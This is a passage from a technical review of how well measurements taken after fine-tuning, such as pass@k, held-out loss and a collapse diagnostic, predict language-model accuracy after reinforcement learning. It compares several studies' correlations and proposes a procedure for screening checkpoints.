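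Simply adding entropy is less promising. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that studies of GRPO and related methods have found little or no clear benefit from standard entropy bonuses. Together with the random-reward results, this finding is a good reason not to treat rising entropy as a sign that training is going well.

Only the pre-training experiment directly contradicts the idea that a higher-entropy starting point leads to a better final model, and it does so in the two larger models. Whether varied solutions are valuable remains largely untested in that experiment, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how many reasoning routes their models used.

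Changing the pre-training objective also differs from changing SFT. Wu and colleagues' models learned from 500 billion tokens of varied text, in which similar contexts continue in many ways. SFT often repeats a small set of demonstrations with one solution per problem, which pushes the model much harder towards certainty. Setting β to −0.25 never changes a token's weight by more than about 14%, a small adjustment compared with 32 passes through the same data. A model can become somewhat more precise in pre-training without losing coverage and still lose coverage through excessive SFT.

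The formula may not have the same effect in fine-tuning as in pre-training. As β becomes very large, the weight on each token approaches the token's own probability, which is the weighting used by DFT, one of the SFT losses in the previous section. A β of 0.5 raised entropy in pre-training, but DFT made answers less varied than cross-entropy did. The difference could come from the strength of the reweighting or from the stage of training. Fine-tuning the same base model with several moderate values of β, and measuring pass@k before and after GRPO, would help to separate these explanations.

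## Whether measurements taken before reinforcement learning predict its result

Developers can predict fairly well which fine-tuned checkpoint will be most accurate after reinforcement learning if the candidates differ only in their demonstrations or in how long they were trained. Pass@64 is the best-tested predictor in these cases, and it ranks checkpoints much better than single-attempt accuracy does. No measurement has proved reliable for comparing checkpoints trained with different losses.

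### The largest test

Kang and colleagues used more than a million GPU hours to study whether measurements taken before reinforcement learning predict its result. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base on worked solutions to mathematics problems. They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measured accuracy as the average pass@1 over seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem.

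One set of experiments kept the source of the demonstrations fixed and varied the number of demonstrations and epochs. The other used one epoch of training and varied the choice of demonstrations: the shortest, the longest, a random sample or a mixture. The shortest had around 700 tokens and the longest around 8,000.

Repeating demonstrations during SFT raised accuracy before reinforcement learning more than accuracy after it. Mistral's SFT accuracy kept improving for four epochs, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning levelled off after two. In one comparison on MATH-500, Llama models trained on more varied demonstrations without repetition were about 5 points behind before reinforcement learning and about 6 points ahead after it. However, for the same amount of computation, two epochs usually did better than one epoch on twice as many unique examples, both before and after reinforcement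 learning.

Short demonstrations had a similar effect. They resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them quickly and its SFT accuracy rises fast. After reinforcement learning, however, models trained on short demonstrations were clearly less accurate than models trained on random ones.

### Predicting the final accuracy

Kang and colleagues tested whether pass@64 measured before reinforcement learning predicts final accuracy better than pass@1 does. They reasoned that GRPO mostly trains a model to do reliably what it can already do occasionally.

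Pass@64 had a higher rank correlation with final accuracy than pass@1 did. When the number of demonstrations and epochs varied, the correlation was 0.95 for pass@64 and 0.75 for pass@1 with Llama, and 0.92 and 0.78 with Mistral. When the choice of demonstrations varied, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.69 with Llama, and 0.98 and 0.70 with Mistral.

They also tried to predict the final accuracy itself. They fitted a straight line to half of the models, used it to predict the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The table gives the average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the mean.

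| What varied | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of demonstrations and epochs | Llama | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Number of demonstrations and epochs | Mistral | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Choice of demonstrations | Llama | 0.58 | 0.92 | – |
| Choice of demonstrations | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.98 | – |

Pass@64 was a better predictor than pass@1 in all four cases, but for Mistral with varying epochs it ranked the models much better than it predicted their scores. That estimate is also imprecise, with a reported standard error of 0.32.

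### Held-out loss

The second predictor is held-out loss, the model's cross-entropy loss on demonstrations not used in training. With repeated epochs, the training loss keeps falling, but the held-out loss eventually rises as the model memorises its examples. Kang and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher held-out loss gained less from reinforcement learning, even when their SFT accuracy was still improving. The rank correlation with final accuracy was 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 for Mistral, close to that of pass@64. Held-out loss takes much less computation than pass@64 because it requires one pass over existing text and no sampling.

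Held-out loss does not work for comparing datasets if each model's held-out examples come from its own dataset. For example, a well-trained model might have a loss of about 0.3 nats per token on short solutions and 0.5 on long ones, only because the short ones are more predictable. A model trained and tested on short solutions would then appear better than one trained and tested on long ones, regardless of how well either one reasons. Kang and colleagues therefore used held-out loss only when the source of the data stayed the same.

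A shared validation set may solve this problem. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, held out 199 problems with solutions and used them to compare models trained on datasets of about 1,000 to 889,000 examples. They report that the lowest validation loss a model reaches during SFT is a reliable guide to its performance ceiling after reinforcement learning. Two qualifications apply:

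- The training and validation solutions were all in the style of DeepSeek-R1, so the result may not carry over to datasets from different teachers.
- The ceiling is an extrapolation. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to performance as reinforcement learning used more computation, and took the level at which the curve flattens out.

Ding and colleagues also found that switching to reinforcement learning worked best when the validation loss had levelled off or just begun to rise. This fits the results for Mistral, where a second epoch helped and further epochs did not.

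### How far to trust these correlations

The correlations come from only 16 Llama and 10 Mistral models when the training settings varied, and only 17 and 12 when the demonstrations varied. For the varied demonstrations, each correlation is an average over three groups with different SFT budgets, and each group has only about four Mistral models. In a group of four, swapping two models with adjacent ranks lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8.

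Each final score is also the highest of at least 16, because Kang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each SFT recipe and evaluated at least four checkpoints from each run. The best of 16 independent measurements is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above their mean. If the noise were the same for every recipe, taking the highest score would raise all the scores equally and barely affect their order. But it favours recipes with erratic results, and it ignores runs that collapse. The correlations therefore show how well the earlier measurements predict the best model from several tries. A developer who can do only one run would want to know the average result and the risk of collapse.

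Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the prediction tests because its final accuracy was similar after most kinds of SFT. This is reasonable, since the order of nearly equal scores is mostly noise, but it means the correlations come only from models for which the choice of SFT mattered. The tests also did not cover whether to use SFT at all. SFT greatly improved Qwen3's accuracy before reinforcement learning, but in one comparison only the longest demonstrations and an equal mixture of longest and shortest led to a better final model than reinforcement learning alone.

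### Nineteen models trained with different losses

Predicting the result becomes harder when the SFT loss varies. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced PEAR, compares 19 models based on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The losses include ordinary cross-entropy, PEAR, penalties for drifting from the original model, and several that train mainly on tokens to which the model already assigns high or low probability. All the models were fine-tuned on logic puzzles and then went through the same reinforcement learning.

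The ranking of the fine-tuning losses after reinforcement learning did not match their ranking before it by either pass@1 or pass@k. TopLogP, a loss that trains only on demonstrated tokens whose probability is above a threshold, had one of the worst results with the 1.7B model, where accuracy fell from 20.0% to 10.0% during reinforcement learning, but the second-best result with the 4B model, where accuracy rose from 33.75% to 58.76%.

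The paper's detailed scores give the following rank correlations with final pass@1.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.40 | −0.14 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.49 | 0.13 | – |

The negative correlation for pass@128 is weak evidence against the idea that coverage matters, because it depends on three doubtful measurements. Ordinary SFT has a pass@128 of 20.0%, lower than its pass@8 of 27.5%, and one PEAR run also has a lower pass@128 than pass@8. The paper also reports a pass@64 of 52.5% for PEAR in a separate test with the default settings, but the two pass@128 scores it lists for PEAR are only 31.25% and 32.5%. Without these three models, the correlation for the remaining six is +0.74.

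Six models are too few to show that pass@128 predicts the result of reinforcement learning, but the original nine are not good evidence that it doesn't. The test is also noisy, since an accuracy of 20% on about 80 puzzles, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of 4.5 points. The study is therefore better evidence that pass@1 is unreliable across losses than that pass@k is unreliable.

*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) gives an even clearer example of pass@1 failing to predict the result of reinforcement learning. It compares five ways of preparing a model with data that contain no written reasoning. Four of the resulting models had accuracies of 45.9% to 48.8% before reinforcement learning and gained 3.3 to 10.3 points from it. The fifth, trained with Mixed SFT, started at 27.5% and reached 61.1%, the highest final accuracy. A plausible explanation is that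 this model had learned useful knowledge but no longer wrote out its reasoning well, a problem that reinforcement learning could correct.

### When the model almost never succeeds

Reinforcement learning can succeed even when pass@64 is zero beforehand. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested this using an artificial task with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem requires a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G.

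Qu proposes measuring two things before reinforcement learning. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, which pass@k estimates. Primitive coverage is how well the model carries out each required step when told exactly what to do. A model that can perform every step but rarely completes a solution has trouble combining the steps, while one that fails at individual steps may need to learn them first.

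Qu applied six kinds of SFT to each of three small models, producing 18 checkpoints. Some checkpoints learned only F and others learned both operations separately. Each group included checkpoints trained on 0, 100 or 300 additional examples that combined the operations. Qu measured each checkpoint's pass@64 on 150 held-out problems, then ran GRPO from it three times. The table shows four of the six kinds of SFT.

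| SFT | Model | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 47.6% |
| F and G separately | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% |
| F, plus 300 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.3% | 17.2% |
| F, plus 300 combinations | Gemma-3-1B | 2.0% | 23.4% |
| F, plus 300 combinations | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 39.9% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0% | 45.2% |
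| F and G, plus 100 combinations | Gemma-3-1B | 63.3% | 97.9% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3% | 98.8% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | Gemma-3-1B | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.3% | 86.8% |

All three models that had learned F and G separately could perform both almost perfectly, yet two of them never improved during reinforcement learning. The models that had seen G only within combinations almost always failed to perform it alone. Reinforcement learning still improved all three that had trained on 300 combinations, but none of those that had trained on 100. The three that improved could use G within combinations, which testing it alone did not reveal. Qu concludes that the experiments do not establish that measuring primitive coverage improves predictions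 based on full-solution support.

Gemma improved from zero because it could already solve a few of the training problems. In 64 attempts at each of 2,000 problems, it had already solved six at least once. If it solved each of them only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, the held-out test's 9,600 attempts would include no successes about 64% of the time. GRPO depends on whether the model ever succeeds on the training problems, which a small held-out test may not detect.

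Across all 18 checkpoints, pass@1 after reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with pass@64 before training and 0.89 with pass@1 before training, so pass@64 was barely better as a predictor. The checkpoints ranged from complete failure to near-perfect accuracy, which makes them easy to rank by either measure. The correlation between pass@64 and the gain in pass@1 was lower, at 0.69, partly because the strongest checkpoints had little room to improve.

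### Predicting improvement is harder than predicting accuracy

Final accuracy is easier to predict than improvement because a model that starts out better often finishes better, whatever reinforcement learning adds. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) measured this difference in predictability for individual problems. It used 18 training runs, with reinforcement learning and related methods, from two 1.5-billion-parameter models, and looked at problems that the starting models solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts.

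Different runs from the same model mostly improved on the same problems. Duan used this agreement to estimate the most variation that any predictor could explain. Measurements available before training, including success rates and the probability of a correct solution, explained 30% and 24% of this explainable variation for improvement, but 54% and 58% for final accuracy. The starting model's success rate on a problem correlated only weakly with improvement on that problem (0.19 and 0.29).

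The result of an earlier run from the same starting model was a better predictor. Its average correlation with a new run's improvements was 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best measurement of the starting model. This is useful for choosing training problems, but a result from one SFT checkpoint may be a poor predictor for another. Improvements on the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25, even though DeepSeek had made one of them by fine-tuning the other on R1's solutions.

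He et al. used a short diagnostic run to try to predict how much whole models would improve. They trained each model to agree with the majority of its own answers and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards were accurate, which they call the Model Collapse Step. Across seven models from three families, models that took longer to reach this step improved more in ordinary reinforcement learning. The gap between pass@256 and pass@1 predicted improvement less reliably.

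With the fastest settings, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and four after 112 to 195. A strong correlation could therefore mostly reflect the gap between these two groups, and the method may not separate similar checkpoints. The method used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full reinforcement learning. But measuring pass@256 on the 30 AIME problems at the same response length would take only about 0.38 billion. According to He and colleagues, the diagnostic needs no reference answers, although judging the accuracy of the rewards would seem to require them.

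Choosing between unrelated base models may require a different kind of measurement. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a base model assigns a higher probability to a good response than to one with deliberate flaws. On a test of complex instructions, this frequency had a correlation of 0.91 with the scores of the models' instruction-tuned versions. The models range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, so part of the correlation probably reflects differences in general ability.

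### Which predictor suits which choice

The table compares the studies that relate measurements of a checkpoint to its result after reinforcement learning. All the figures are rank correlations.

| Study | What varied | Outcome after RL | Checkpoints | Pass@1 | Pass@k | Other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, Llama | Number of demonstrations and epochs | Best pass@1 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.95 (k = 64) | Held-out loss, 0.94 |
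| Kang and colleagues, Mistral | Number of demonstrations and epochs | Best pass@1 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 (k = 64) | Held-out loss, 0.90 |
| Kang and colleagues, Llama | Choice of demonstrations | Best pass@1 | 17 | 0.69 | 0.94 (k = 64) | – |
| Kang and colleagues, Mistral | Choice of demonstrations | Best pass@1 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.98 (k = 64) | – |
| PEAR paper, 1.7B | Loss | Pass@1 | 12, or 9 for pass@128 | 0.40 | −0.47 (k = 128) | – |
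| PEAR paper, 4B | Loss | Pass@1 | 8 | 0.49 | 0.13 (k = 8) | – |
| Qu | Skills taught and base model | Pass@1 | 18 | 0.89 | 0.90 (k = 64) | – |
| Aphale and Liu, Qwen | Epochs | Peak pass@10 | 5, with 3 seeds each | −0.75 | – | First-token entropy, 0.69 |

Held-out loss and pass@64 both predict the result of reinforcement learning well for checkpoints trained on the same data for different lengths of time. Pass@64 is better for comparing models trained on different datasets, unless one validation set suits them all. The evidence conflicts for models fine-tuned with different loss functions. TailSFT had both higher pass@16 and better final accuracy, but the results for PEAR and its competitors show no reliable pattern.

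Pass@k is also a less useful predictor when its values are close together. In Aphale and Liu's experiments, pass@64 barely changed while later performance differed widely, so small errors in pass@64 could have changed the ranking. Pass@k is more informative for weaker models. For example, Bansal and colleagues found that pre-training checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

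*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists entropy, held-out loss and pass@k as measures for choosing checkpoints, but the evidence for entropy is much weaker. Aphale and Liu's correlation comes from one model whose entropy fell as SFT went on. He and colleagues found that base models had higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner in the diagnostic run.

### A procedure for comparing checkpoints

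These results suggest the following procedure for a developer with about five candidates. The sample sizes are examples for problems whose answers can be checked automatically.

1. **Use the same conditions for every candidate.** Include the model without SFT. Sample at the temperature and maximum length planned for reinforcement learning, and record how many responses reach the length limit.
2. **Compute the loss on a shared set of held-out demonstrations.** This requires no sampling. Following Kang and colleagues, drop any candidate that has both lower accuracy and a higher loss than another. Skip this step if the candidates used different losses, since some losses deliberately leave parts of the demonstrations unlearned.
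3. **Sample from the training problems.** With 32 responses to each of 500 problems, this takes 16,000 responses per candidate. Estimate the share of groups that would contain both correct and incorrect answers. A very low share is a warning, but as Gemma's results show, even zero successes in a sample do not prove that a long run would find none.
4. **Measure pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64 on held-out problems.** With 128 responses to each of 300 problems, this takes 38,400 responses per candidate. If two candidates differ on 10% of the problems at k = 64, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so a gap of two or three points should not decide the choice.
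5. **Run reinforcement learning from the best two or three candidates.** Use at least two seeds if possible, and compare the results on problems that played no part in the selection.

Screening five candidates with steps 3 and 4 takes about 272,000 responses, a third as many as one full run. A run that goes through 17,000 problems three times, with 16 rollouts per problem each time, generates 816,000 responses and also needs compute to update the model. Kang and colleagues' runs took up to five days on eight A100 GPUs, so the screening would usually save compute overall if it avoided even one run.

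Short trial runs can reveal an early collapse, but they are a poor way to choose the model that will perform best after full training. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best. Pass@1 and pass@k also do not reveal some causes of collapse, such as the numerical mismatch in the tool-use experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

With many more candidates, it can be worth running reinforcement learning on a few of them and fitting a line between pass@64 and final accuracy. When only the demonstrations varied, a line fitted to three Llama models predicted the other 14 with an average R² of 0.89, and one fitted to four Mistral models predicted the other eight with 0.98. When the number of demonstrations and epochs varied, lines fitted to three models gave 0.80 for Llama but only 0.52 for Mistral, for which held-out loss gave 0.73.
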